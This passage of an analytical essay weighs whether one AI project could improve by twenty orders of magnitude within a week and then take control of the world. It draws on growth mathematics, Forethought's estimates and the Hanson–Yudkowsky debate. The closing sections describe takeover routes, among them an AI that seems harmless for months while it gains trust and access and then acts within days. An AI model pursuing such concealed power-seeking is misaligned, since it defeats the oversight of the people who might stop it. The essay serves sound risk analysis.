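- The gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … add up without limit.

To reach infinity at a finite date, A must grow without limit and the turns must take a finite total time. Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the turns take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a day and so on, the total time has no limit, so even a loop that multiplies A by 2^A every turn never reaches infinity at a finite date. If the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 of a day instead, the total time is finite, and a loop that adds only 1/n to A each turn does reach infinity, because the sum of those additions has no limit.

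The rule is less decisive for the one-week claim than it may seem, because twenty orders of magnitude is a finite amount of growth. The sequence 1, 2, 6, 42 and so on passes 10^20 on its seventh turn, so with day-long turns it would get there in a week, even though it never reaches infinity. The loop with turns of 1/n^1.01 days does reach infinity, but only after about a hundred days. The claim depends on how many turns fit into the week and how much each one gains.

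The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same border between explosive and fast growth. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he assumed that people and computers both add to the world's knowledge, and that the computers' contribution is proportional to their total power. If that power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, because both the number of computers and the power of each one increase, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec was surprised that such a modest assumption could produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he showed that the border is just above proportional growth. In his equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which is similar to the kA·log(A) curve, x stays finite, but squaring the factor in brackets produces a singularity.

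The same border appears in the length of the turns of the loop. Suppose the first turn takes a day. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, about 615 turns fit into a week. If it is n² times as fast, infinitely many turns fit into 40 hours. Growing by twenty orders of magnitude in 615 turns requires a gain of about 8% per turn, so even the loop on the slow side of Moravec's border could satisfy the claim if its first turn took only a day.

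Rising growth rates are not a reliable sign that a curve will reach infinity in a finite time. Ord's example is a measure of intelligence that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It takes about 30 months to rise by twenty orders of magnitude, and even then it still takes a week to double. Because no short stretch of data can show whether growth will become infinite in a finite time, Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times.

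### When the turns stop getting shorter

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, since each way of improving an AI probably takes some minimum amount of time. If generations stop getting shorter and each one still improves the AI by the same percentage, the explosion becomes ordinary exponential growth, though it may be very fast.

For example, suppose the first cycle takes 100 days, each later cycle is 10% shorter than the one before, and every cycle makes the AI 50% more capable. With no minimum cycle length, capability reaches infinity after 1,000 days, and it passes 10^20 times its starting level a few minutes before that. Now suppose no cycle can take less than a day. The first 44 cycles are unaffected, and capability grows by nearly eight orders of magnitude in those 990 days. After that, capability grows 50% a day, so the remaining twelve orders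 of magnitude to 10^20 take ten weeks instead of ten days. At that rate, the AI becomes 17 times as capable in a week.

Ord finds it quite plausible that progress would roughly start out exponential at the pace of human research, speed up as automation shortened each improvement cycle, become exponential again at the faster pace of machines, and then level off as it approached some limit.

The percentage gained per turn could also keep rising, which would keep growth faster than exponential even if turns stayed the same length. But each turn would then need a bigger discovery than the last. In the sequence that goes from 42 to 1,806, the seventh turn would have to make the AI ten trillion times as capable. If ideas get harder to find, the gain per turn is more likely to shrink.

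A delay can also go directly into the research equation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that the usual version of the equation can't show the effect of a deployment lag. If an AI system only starts contributing to research a time T after it is developed, the equation becomes dA/dt = f(A(t − T)). Ord points out that if T is fixed, growth can still be faster than exponential but can't reach infinity at a finite date.

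In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord also says that self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible. He warns that progress could be dangerously fast even without one. If self-improvement only made research a steady ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### How long real loops take

The shorter the turn, the smaller the gain it needs to produce.

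| Length of a turn | Complete turns in a week | Gain per turn for twenty orders of magnitude | For ten orders | For three orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month or more | 0 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| A day | 7 | 720-fold | 27-fold | 2.7-fold |
| An hour | 168 | 32% | 15% | 4% |
| A minute | 10,080 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.07% |

AI developers already have loops of very different lengths. The durations below come from Ord and from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

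| What improves | Time for one turn |
|---|---|
| The software around a model | seconds at the fastest |
| A model's later training, such as fine-tuning | a day to months |
| A new leading model, trained from scratch | about three months |
| Chip designs and manufacturing methods | many months |
| The number of chip factories | years |
| The basic technology for printing chips | decades |

The software around a model, often called its scaffold or harness, gives it instructions, tools and a way to store notes. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold and start using the new one almost immediately, so this loop is easily short enough for the one-week claim. However, Ord thinks an agent would soon run out of improvements if it kept redesigning its scaffold without changing the underlying model.

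Post-training enhancements include better prompts and tools, as well as fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Forethought thinks developers could implement and test some of these in a day, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that selected enhancements improve performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The one-week claim needs a 720-fold gain every day, so even the best of these would fall far short. For growth of only ten orders of magnitude, a developer would still need to find an enhancement near the top of that range every day for a week, and could use each one only once. Growth of three orders seems much less far-fetched, since it needs a 2.7-fold gain each day, which is below the bottom of the range.

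Some improvements take effect only when a developer repeats pretraining, the long first stage in which a new model learns from a huge amount of data. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, estimates how much this would slow self-improvement. If a training method becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time, so gains used to shorten training can't also make the AI more capable.

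Davidson's central guess is that software efficiency has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. Halving the training time as well takes one more doubling, for a total of six. That delay is small, but it matters more in extreme scenarios where one doubling would otherwise be enough, because retraining raises the number to two.

He also ran a simple simulation that starts when AI has just automated its own research. It splits computing power equally between finding better methods and retraining the AI, and measures how long software takes to reach infinity.

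| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | New methods take effect at once | First training run lasts 30 days | First training run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Even the most aggressive case takes more than five weeks without retraining and about fourteen weeks with 30-day runs. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter first or post-training enhancements are large. His simulation leaves out such enhancements and improvements in how efficiently a finished model runs, either of which might make an explosion much faster. It also assumes that training is still slow when full automation arrives, but if research speeds up gradually, developers will probably have shortened their training runs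 by then.

Automation would end delays from waiting for people, but the chips would still need time to compute. Cutting a 100-day training run to one day on the same chips would require software to become 100 times as efficient, and cutting it to an hour would require a 2,400-fold gain, or 3.4 orders of magnitude. The work also has to be divisible among many chips, because adding chips doesn't speed up calculations that must happen in sequence.

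Smaller experiments also save time. A test that uses a thousandth of the computing of a 100-day run takes 2.4 hours on the same chips, so AI researchers could try several ideas in a day, one after another. But finding a better training method doesn't immediately improve the AIs that found it. If the method only works from the start of pretraining, they have to train successors before it helps.

Hardware loops are slower still. A chip factory can sometimes start printing a new design without delay, but Forethought expects it to take many months to print enough chips to matter. New manufacturing methods also require factories to install new machines. Forethought argues that the slowest steps need not limit the speed of the others, because developers would automate the fast loops first and the resulting AI could find ways to shorten the slow ones. In its "rapid" scenario, the software explosion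 that makes this possible takes months.

Forethought also guesses that the fastest progress possible in theory could double effective compute about once a day. It bases this partly on the one-day test of post-training enhancements, and partly on fruit flies, whose populations can double within days. Each new fly has a brain, so a kind of computing hardware can double that quickly in nature. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can, and general-purpose hardware may take longer to copy.

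At one doubling a day, growth of twenty orders of magnitude would take more than nine weeks. One week would bring 128-fold growth, or about two orders of magnitude. The one-week claim therefore needs doublings about ten times as fast as this theoretical speed. Forethought doesn't treat one day as a firm minimum, and says doublings could be faster if AI found better post-training enhancements, at least until they ran low.

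### How much room there is

Growth must stop when there is nothing left to improve, however short the improvement cycle is. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the room for improvement in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

| Source of growth | Estimated headroom | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 orders (range 9 to 15) | 12 |
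| Better chip technology | about 6 orders | 18 |
| More chips, powered from Earth | about 5 orders | 23 |
| More chips, powered by all the sun's output | about 9 further orders | 32 |

The summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives about 13 orders of magnitude for software, but the main text gives 12. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

The software estimate starts with the human brain, which performs something like 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed that training an AI to the level of top human experts would take about 10^29 operations, extrapolating from the growth in training compute between earlier GPT models. If the AI could learn as much per operation as the brain does, training would become 100,000 times as efficient, a gain of five orders of magnitude.

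Forethought then added another four to ten orders of magnitude because the brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and an AI could learn from much better material. Brains also have to be made of living cells, and people can share what they know only through slow channels such as speech.

The first five orders of magnitude depend on the guess about training compute. If an equally capable AI needed only 10^27 operations, the headroom would shrink by two orders. The remaining four to ten are mostly judgement, since nobody has built a learner better than the brain. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods. The estimate covers only training efficiency, so other software improvements could add to the headroom.

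The physics behind the chip estimate is firmer. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at room temperature one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought assumes that a simple 8-bit calculation erases about ten bits, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 per joule, leaving room for 6.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about two of these seem reachable with the present kind of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

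Forethought used electricity supply to estimate how much the number of chips could grow. It estimated that AI chips consumed 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Multiplying these gives 300,000-fold growth, a little over five orders of magnitude. AI's share of electricity has grown since then, but even a tenfold increase would reduce the room for further growth by only one order of magnitude.

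On these figures, software and chip technology together allow growth of 18 orders of magnitude, so growth of 20 orders would also need more chips. Software provides 15 orders at the top of the range, so hardware would have to provide at least the other five. Reaching all 20 by improving and building things would therefore require making new chips, and probably building new factories, within the same week.

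A seed AI could avoid part of this problem by taking over a hundred million existing chips, which would add eight orders of magnitude to the twelve from software. But the software gains would still take time. An advanced AI chip from a few years ago performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. A hundred million of these chips, running at full speed, would need about 12 days for a single training run of 10^29 operations. Newer chips are several times as fast, but training rarely uses chips at full capacity, so even one run could take much of the week.

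The estimate of software headroom is also the best argument that defenders of fast progress have for a short improvement cycle. If training became as efficient as the human brain, a run that now takes 100 days could take a minute and a half on the same chips, provided the work could be split up enough. Pretraining would then no longer rule out hourly cycles. However, the developer would first have to find those five orders of magnitude in efficiency, and would start with cycles that last for months or depend on post-training alone.

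Growth could also stop well before these limits. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best possible program for the same chips, and that some skills may depend on information missing from the available training data. The first AI able to improve itself might also have weaknesses that keep it from improving much.

### Quality, and smaller explosions

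One reply is that an AI could use its research time to become more intelligent as well as more efficient. Ord therefore describes models that cover only efficiency as something of a lower bound on what might happen. A small change in how an AI thinks might give it abilities that no number of copies of the old version would have.

Forethought's measure includes some gains in quality, because it treats a better training method as equivalent to extra training compute. If past patterns continue, Forethought expects the remaining room for software improvement to allow about four more advances as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Those two steps took language models from often becoming incoherent within a page to passing many professional exams. The measure does not count abilities that older methods could not produce with any amount of computing, and nobody knows how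 many of those there are. Improvements of this kind could get around the estimated limits on efficiency, but the AI would still need time to discover and test them, then train them into a new version.

Another reply is that an AI may need far less than twenty orders of magnitude of improvement. A project with a leading developer's budget is three or four orders below world output, and Greenblatt's example of a million-fold improvement, which already sounds transformative, is six. Even the low end of Forethought's range for software is enough to cover either. A software explosion slows after about three orders in its "bumpy" scenario and continues for six or more in its "rapid" scenario.

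I find this the more persuasive of the two replies, because it leaves enough room for improvement without assuming an unknown kind of intelligence. The remaining obstacle is the length of the improvement cycle. At Forethought's theoretical speed of one doubling a day, a thousandfold improvement would take ten days and a millionfold improvement twenty. Both are close enough to a week that the exact number matters little, but they assume the project is already improving a hundred times as fast as AI did in early 2025.

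## Whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world and take control of it

A project that improves a thousandfold in ten days overtakes everyone else only if they improve much more slowly. Suppose it starts with a thousandth of the rest of the world's capability, about ten doublings behind, and doubles every day. If the rest of the world barely improves, the project catches up in about ten days. If the rest of the world doubles every two days, catching up takes about twenty days, and if it also doubles every day, the project never catches up. So someone can accept that growth would be very fast and still doubt that it would be confined to one project, which is roughly Hanson's position.

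### Out-innovating everyone at once

Hanson restated his objection in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He treats intelligence as average skill across many mental tasks. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, meaning pieces of skill or knowledge that work together. Companies and researchers everywhere already try to improve such modules and sell or publish much of what they find. A small project starts with the same tools as everyone else. To take over the world, it has to innovate faster than all those people combined, because beating any single rival would still leave it a tiny part of the whole.

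Hanson doesn't think feedback loops change this, since better software also helps outsiders write better software. A project that keeps its discoveries secret stops others from building on them, but it also gives up the money it could have earned by selling them. He compared belief in a single invented superintelligence to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. This person, having heard that industry was coming and involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it around in the town square until everyone obeyed.

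The argument about money is a weak objection to a very fast rise, because customers take weeks or months to buy and pay. A project that expected to dominate within days would lose almost nothing by not selling anything. The need to beat everyone else combined is much harder to avoid.

Hanson also used the real example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. In a post reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson asked what odds anyone should have given this team of taking over the world. The team had seen the potential of computers long before most people, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools hadn't made it radically more productive, even at improving those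 tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky blamed a weak loop, in which too little of what the team produced helped it produce more. But he accepted Hanson's list of conditions that help one competitor pull far ahead, such as early wins that make later wins easier and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. They also agreed that the gap shrinks when information leaks, or when competitors use common standards or depend on one another for supplies. They disagreed about which of these conditions would hold for AI.

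### Accumulated knowledge against better design

In *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010), Hanson made fun of the idea that a few crucial choices could put one project far ahead by applying it to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organised the city, though nobody deeply understands why it works. Hanson imagined some brilliant people finding a mathematical theory of cities and using it to build a much better one. Everyone moves there, and its owners spend the profits on an even better theory and eventually on a war machine. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because cities work well when people get a great many details right. He thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that gradual changes usually beat a complete redesign.

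Hanson found support in the experience of Douglas Lenat, who built Eurisko, an early program that could modify some of its own rules. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI researchers overrated architecture, the basic design of a system, and that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. He then started Cyc, a project in which people entered everyday facts by hand for a program to reason with. Hanson considered this a reasonable approach. If a mind's power comes mostly from knowledge that took many people a long time to gather, a clever new design gives a small project only a modest advantage.

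Yudkowsky expected design to matter far more. With the rise of humans over chimpanzees in mind, he argued that one or two deep insights might be enough, although he also put the number separating existing AI from a powerful self-improver at "about ten". He thought the program Cyc knew almost nothing about the real world. Replacing its English words with meaningless labels, he argued, would leave little more than patterns of symbols.

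He also argued that the rest of the world's greater numbers help it less than one might expect, because separate minds combine poorly. A hundred times as many researchers achieve less in a year than the original group would in a hundred years. Researchers pick the best ideas from one round of work and build on them in the next, and adding people does little to shorten the rounds. Under the square-root rule for research labour, a million people achieve only a thousand times as much as one person, so a single AI as good as one of them but thinking a thousand times as fast could match them all.

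That calculation probably overstates the AI's advantage. The square-root rule applies to people crowded into the same research, while a million people spread over different fields duplicate much less of each other's work. The AI would also have to wait for its experiments. But the argument shows that a project with far less than half of the world's labour could still innovate faster than everyone else if it could think quickly and avoid waiting.

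Yudkowsky's last reply was that AI projects share little. In 2008 no AI developer could buy learned knowledge and plug it into a new system. Even two AIs with identical code would form their own concepts on seeing an apple for the first time, so their thoughts would be "written in a different language". Improvements to a program's code would be just as hard to trade between different designs. An AI that improved itself would therefore keep most of its gains and compound them. Hanson expected the variety of designs to be temporary. New technologies often begin in many styles, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on a few standard ones that everyone can copy.

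### First movers' shrinking shares

In *History of Transition Inequality* (2008), Hanson also looked at what happened to the groups that started earlier growth modes. His figures are mostly for their descendants.

| Transition | How the first movers did |
|---|---|
| Early humans | At most a few thousand people at some points gave rise to everyone alive now |
| Farming | Incoming farmers made up about 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali |
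| Industry | Western Europe's share of world population fell from about 18% in 1500 to 4%, and its share of descendants rose less than 2.5-fold |

The last figure is a guess that allows for Europeans who settled elsewhere. Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from the Western Europeans of 1500. Half divided by 18% is actually about 2.8, but the difference hardly affects his argument.

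In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he suggested three reasons for the decline. Growth took fewer generations per doubling, so one lineage had less time to replace another before its neighbours caught up. People also got better at sharing information, so an idea could spread without its inventors displacing everyone else. And groups that trade find it harder to displace each other. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders.

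If the pattern held for AI, a single company would still be far from world dominance. OpenAI's expected spending for 2026 is about 1/1,600 of world output, and a 2.5-fold relative gain would raise that to about 1/640.

However, counting descendants understates what Europe gained from industry. A reader commenting on Hanson's post pointed out that people who fear a takeover care about power. European states ruled much of the world by the early twentieth century, though their share of its population was still modest, and Hanson acknowledged that they gained more in output than in descendants. Three transitions are also very few to generalize from, a problem that also affects his estimates of the next doubling time.

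Hanson's reasons are more useful than the trend because we can check each one against AI. He warned that the first reason was sensitive to changes in generation times, and AI systems can produce a new version in days. Information might also leak less from AI projects than it did from farms and factories. Neighbours could watch a farmer sow wheat, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers and sell only the answers. The third reason looks stronger for AI than it did for industry, since an AI developer depends on chip makers and power companies that it doesn't control.

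### Whose predictions held up

The 2008 debate is now old enough to compare with what has happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would typing in facts by hand lead to capable AI? | No | Cyc was promising | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Would one AI handle many kinds of task? | Yes | Expected many specialised modules and systems | Yudkowsky |
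| Would designs converge and developers share improvements? | Very little | Increasingly | Mostly Hanson |
| How much did progress depend on hardware? | Much less than on algorithms | Heavily | Hanson |
| Could AI skip most human knowledge? | Yes, with the right design | No | Unclear |

The row on specialised systems relies partly on Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's view, which Yudkowsky warned might be wrong about what Hanson thought. People who have reviewed the debate disagree about which man was more accurate overall, partly because neither made many precise predictions.

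The dispute over human knowledge shows why. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games and became stronger than the programs that had studied them, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow programs to do well without much accumulated knowledge. Language models, which are far more general, learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In that sense Lenat was right that an AI needs to know a lot, but he was wrong about how it would get that knowledge. A fairly simple design learned most of it from text, without anyone typing in the facts.

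The results on hardware and sharing matter most to whether a local explosion could happen. Yudkowsky thought a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months, and most important advances depended on that growth. Someone could still discover an algorithm that lets a desktop run such a mind. But so far the researchers with the best algorithms have kept buying more chips, which makes it less likely that a small team with little hardware will make a decisive advance.

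Designs have converged too. Most leading systems use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017, and an improvement to it can help with language, images and speech. Researchers have attached image-reading networks to language models, and they can sometimes merge two models by averaging the numbers inside them. Merging usually requires that both models started from the same partly trained network, so Yudkowsky was right that separately trained models are hard to combine directly. Developers mostly train each new model from scratch, but they can still learn from one another by reading papers, hiring each other's staff or training a model on another model's answers.

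This sharing could decline. The leading companies publish less than they used to, and METR's study of Anthropic left out evidence that might have helped competitors. If the most valuable discoveries come from AI systems that a company uses only internally, outsiders may not learn that there is anything to copy.

### Weaker self-improvers come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives another reason to doubt a sudden local rise. He expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to exist before AI that is excellent at it. The mediocre systems would already speed up research, and many companies would use them. The first excellent system would appear in a world that already had many slightly weaker ones, some of them used by rivals. Christiano also expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, so people would see some years of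 obvious acceleration before the fastest growth.

Yudkowsky replied that a gradual rise in ability can still produce a sudden rise in effects, as in Fermi's nuclear pile once k, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, passed 1. Mediocre systems might add almost nothing to research until they crossed some threshold, and businesses and regulators might take so long to put them to use that the economy wouldn't visibly grow before then.

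Events in AI research so far look more like Christiano's version. AI wrote much of Anthropic's code and probably helped speed up the company's progress before any system could do the whole job, and OpenAI was building similar research tools at the same time. His economic forecast has not come true, since world output still takes well over a decade to double. Yudkowsky's version therefore remains possible in a weaker form, in which the research community gets a warning but most of the economy doesn't. A threshold might also lie ahead, when AI systems no longer need people to review their work or choose their experiments.

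### How unimportant a leading project can be

Investors, governments and rivals watch the leading developers too closely for any of them to count as unimportant, so the one-week claim would have to be about a neglected project inside one of them or a small one outside. Suppose a small outside project knows every method the leading developer knows but has only a ten-thousandth of the computing power. If the leader's effective compute is growing nearly 13-fold a year, the project can do only what the leader could do about three and a half years ago. The project might eventually train a capable seed AI on a modest budget, but by then many larger developers would probably have better ones. To get ahead of them, it would need an insight worth about a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, and it would have to find that insight before anyone else did.

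No developer has a long lead either. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, OpenAI more than doubled Anthropic's best score within two months. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. These comparisons cover only models that developers have released or let others test. A company that has used a better model internally for several months is further ahead than its public models show, though its rivals may have unreleased models too.

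Whether a lead of this length matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If the leader and the follower both double their capability every D months, and the follower is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower.

| Doubling time | Lead of one day | Lead of one week | Lead of four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.006 times | 1.04 times | 1.2 times |
| One month | 1.02 times | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |
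| One week | 1.1 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| One day | 2 times | 128 times | 270 million times |
| 2.5 hours | 780 times | 1.7 × 10^20 times | beyond physical limits |

At the current pace, a four-week lead makes the leader about a fifth more capable than its rivals, and a three-month lead makes it about 1.7 times as capable. Neither would let one company defeat all the others together. If AI doubled every 2.5 hours, however, a rival one day behind could not compete. A lead too short to matter one year could therefore be decisive the next if progress sped up enough.

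Accelerating growth widens the gap further. Suppose two companies follow the curve dx/dt = kx², which reaches infinity in a finite time, and one is four weeks behind the other. If the leader has time R left before it reaches infinity and a lead of L, it is (R + L)/R times as capable as the follower. With six months left, it is 15% ahead. With a week left it is five times as capable, with a day left 29 times, and with an hour left more than 670 times. Real growth would leave this curve before it reached infinity, but a close race could still turn into a clear win without either company doing anything differently.

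A follower, however, might skip much of the work by buying access to the leader's model, copying its methods or stealing the model itself. Once the leader approached a limit on what software could do, its progress would slow and the follower would begin to catch up. A brief but enormous lead would bring lasting dominance only if the leader used it to stop the others before they caught up.

### Software moves faster than factories

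The comparison so far has been between AI systems, but power over the physical world also depends on machines, energy and people, which can't improve as fast as software.

For each part of AI production, Forethought estimates how likely progress is to accelerate once AI automates that part. The estimates leave out human obstacles, such as regulation and war.

| What AI automates | Chance that progress accelerates |
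|---|---|
| Software research | about 50% |
| Software and chip design | about 75% |
| Software, chip design and chip production | about 90% |

So software, the fastest loop, is the least certain to accelerate. Acceleration is most likely once AI also automates the slowest step, building chip factories. Physical production has an advantage because a copy of a robot is as useful as the original. If one set of robots and factories can build a second set in a year, the two sets can build two more the next year without any new ideas. Shortages of raw materials could slow this growth, but Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

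In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, software and chip design alone aren't enough, and the full loop starts at about the pace of AI progress in the early 2020s. Its doubling time eventually falls to "months or less". In 2025, Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar guessed that with present physical technology, and with AI doing all the mental work, robots and factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. Very small machines that build things molecule by molecule might eventually reproduce themselves in days or weeks.

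A rough calculation shows why even a year is ambitious. The world's buildings, machines and other produced capital are worth about three years of output. If people consumed nothing and invested everything they produced, the capital stock would take about two years to double (0.69 times three years). For the stock to double in a month, each dollar of capital would have to produce about 25 times as much as it does now. Doubling in a day would require about 760 times as much, and doubling in 2.5 hours about 7,300 times.

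Robots that work day and night could provide some of the first factor of 25, and better designs might provide the rest. The larger factors need a different kind of manufacturing, which is why nanotechnology is important in Yudkowsky's scenario. An AI would have to invent it and then build the first working machines with ordinary laboratory equipment.

Growth from a small base would take time even then. A group of automated factories that produces $10 billion worth of goods a year would have to double its output nearly 14 times to match world output in 2026. That would take almost 14 years if output doubled every year, and about six weeks if it doubled every three days. Only the faster rate comes close to the one-week claim, and the six weeks start after someone has built self-copying factories that produce $10 billion worth of goods a year.

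The kind of explosion also affects who gains power. Forethought expects a software-based explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power strongly among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also required better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power, because they make chips or chipmaking equipment. An explosion that relied on factories might favour countries with a strong industrial base and looser regulation, such as China and the Gulf states. The software-based kind, which is the fastest, is therefore also the most likely to leave a single company far ahead, though that company would still lack the factories its rivals own.

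### Control without economic growth

Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other resources would let it dominate the world completely. He argued that if a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before a second one begins, but that if it lasts years, several projects are likely to be under way at once. He based his estimate of the gap between projects partly on how long countries took to copy each other's nuclear weapons and rockets, which was usually years.

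Even a large technological lead may not be decisive. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it didn't take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and it would have needed armies to occupy the countries it conquered. Its leaders and voters also had many reasons not to try. An AI might lack those reasons, but it would still need some equivalent of an occupying army.

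Defenders of the one-week claim can best reply that control doesn't have to wait for economic growth. Hanson measured power by total capacity, so a project had to match the capacity of the rest of the world before it could defeat it. But rulers govern because soldiers, officials and ordinary people follow their orders, not because their own capacity matches everyone else's. Someone who gains control of an institution can use everything it already owns, and a coup can transfer control of a government in a day without any economic growth. Economic growth rates would therefore be a poor guide to how long an AI would need to take control in this way.

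Small groups have sometimes gained a great deal of power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. He had better weapons, but he also depended on tens of thousands of local allies who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The conquest took more than two years, much of it spent travelling, negotiating and recovering from defeats. Coups are quicker because the people who carry them out usually hold important positions already and have often spent months preparing.

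An AI that thought thousands of times as fast as a person could plan much more quickly, but it couldn't make people decide, travel or change their loyalties at the same speed. It would also have to succeed almost everywhere. If it controlled one government, nearly two hundred others would remain, several of them with nuclear weapons, and any that noticed could resist. People could also disconnect computers and guard buildings in person. Taking over the world within a week would require either very little resistance or technology far beyond anything that exists today.

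Defenders of the one-week claim could argue that the preparation would happen earlier. An AI might spend months gaining people's trust and access to important systems while it seemed harmless, then act within a few days. This is more plausible than doing everything in a week, but it changes the claim. The AI would only have seemed unimportant while it gathered power for months. A short final stage would still be dangerous, because people who learned of the plan on the last day would have little time to respond. The earlier months would give them a chance to discover it, if someone was looking in the right place.

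People could also lose control without any single project winning. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that if many AIs improved together and traded their discoveries, humans would be like a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt new technology. AIs could give improvements to one another, but they couldn't install them in a human brain. Explaining an idea to a person might take an AI the equivalent of a year of its own thinking, and the answer would be slow and unreliable. Hanson's arguments against a local explosion don't rule out an outcome in which growth is widely shared among machines and humans no longer direct it.
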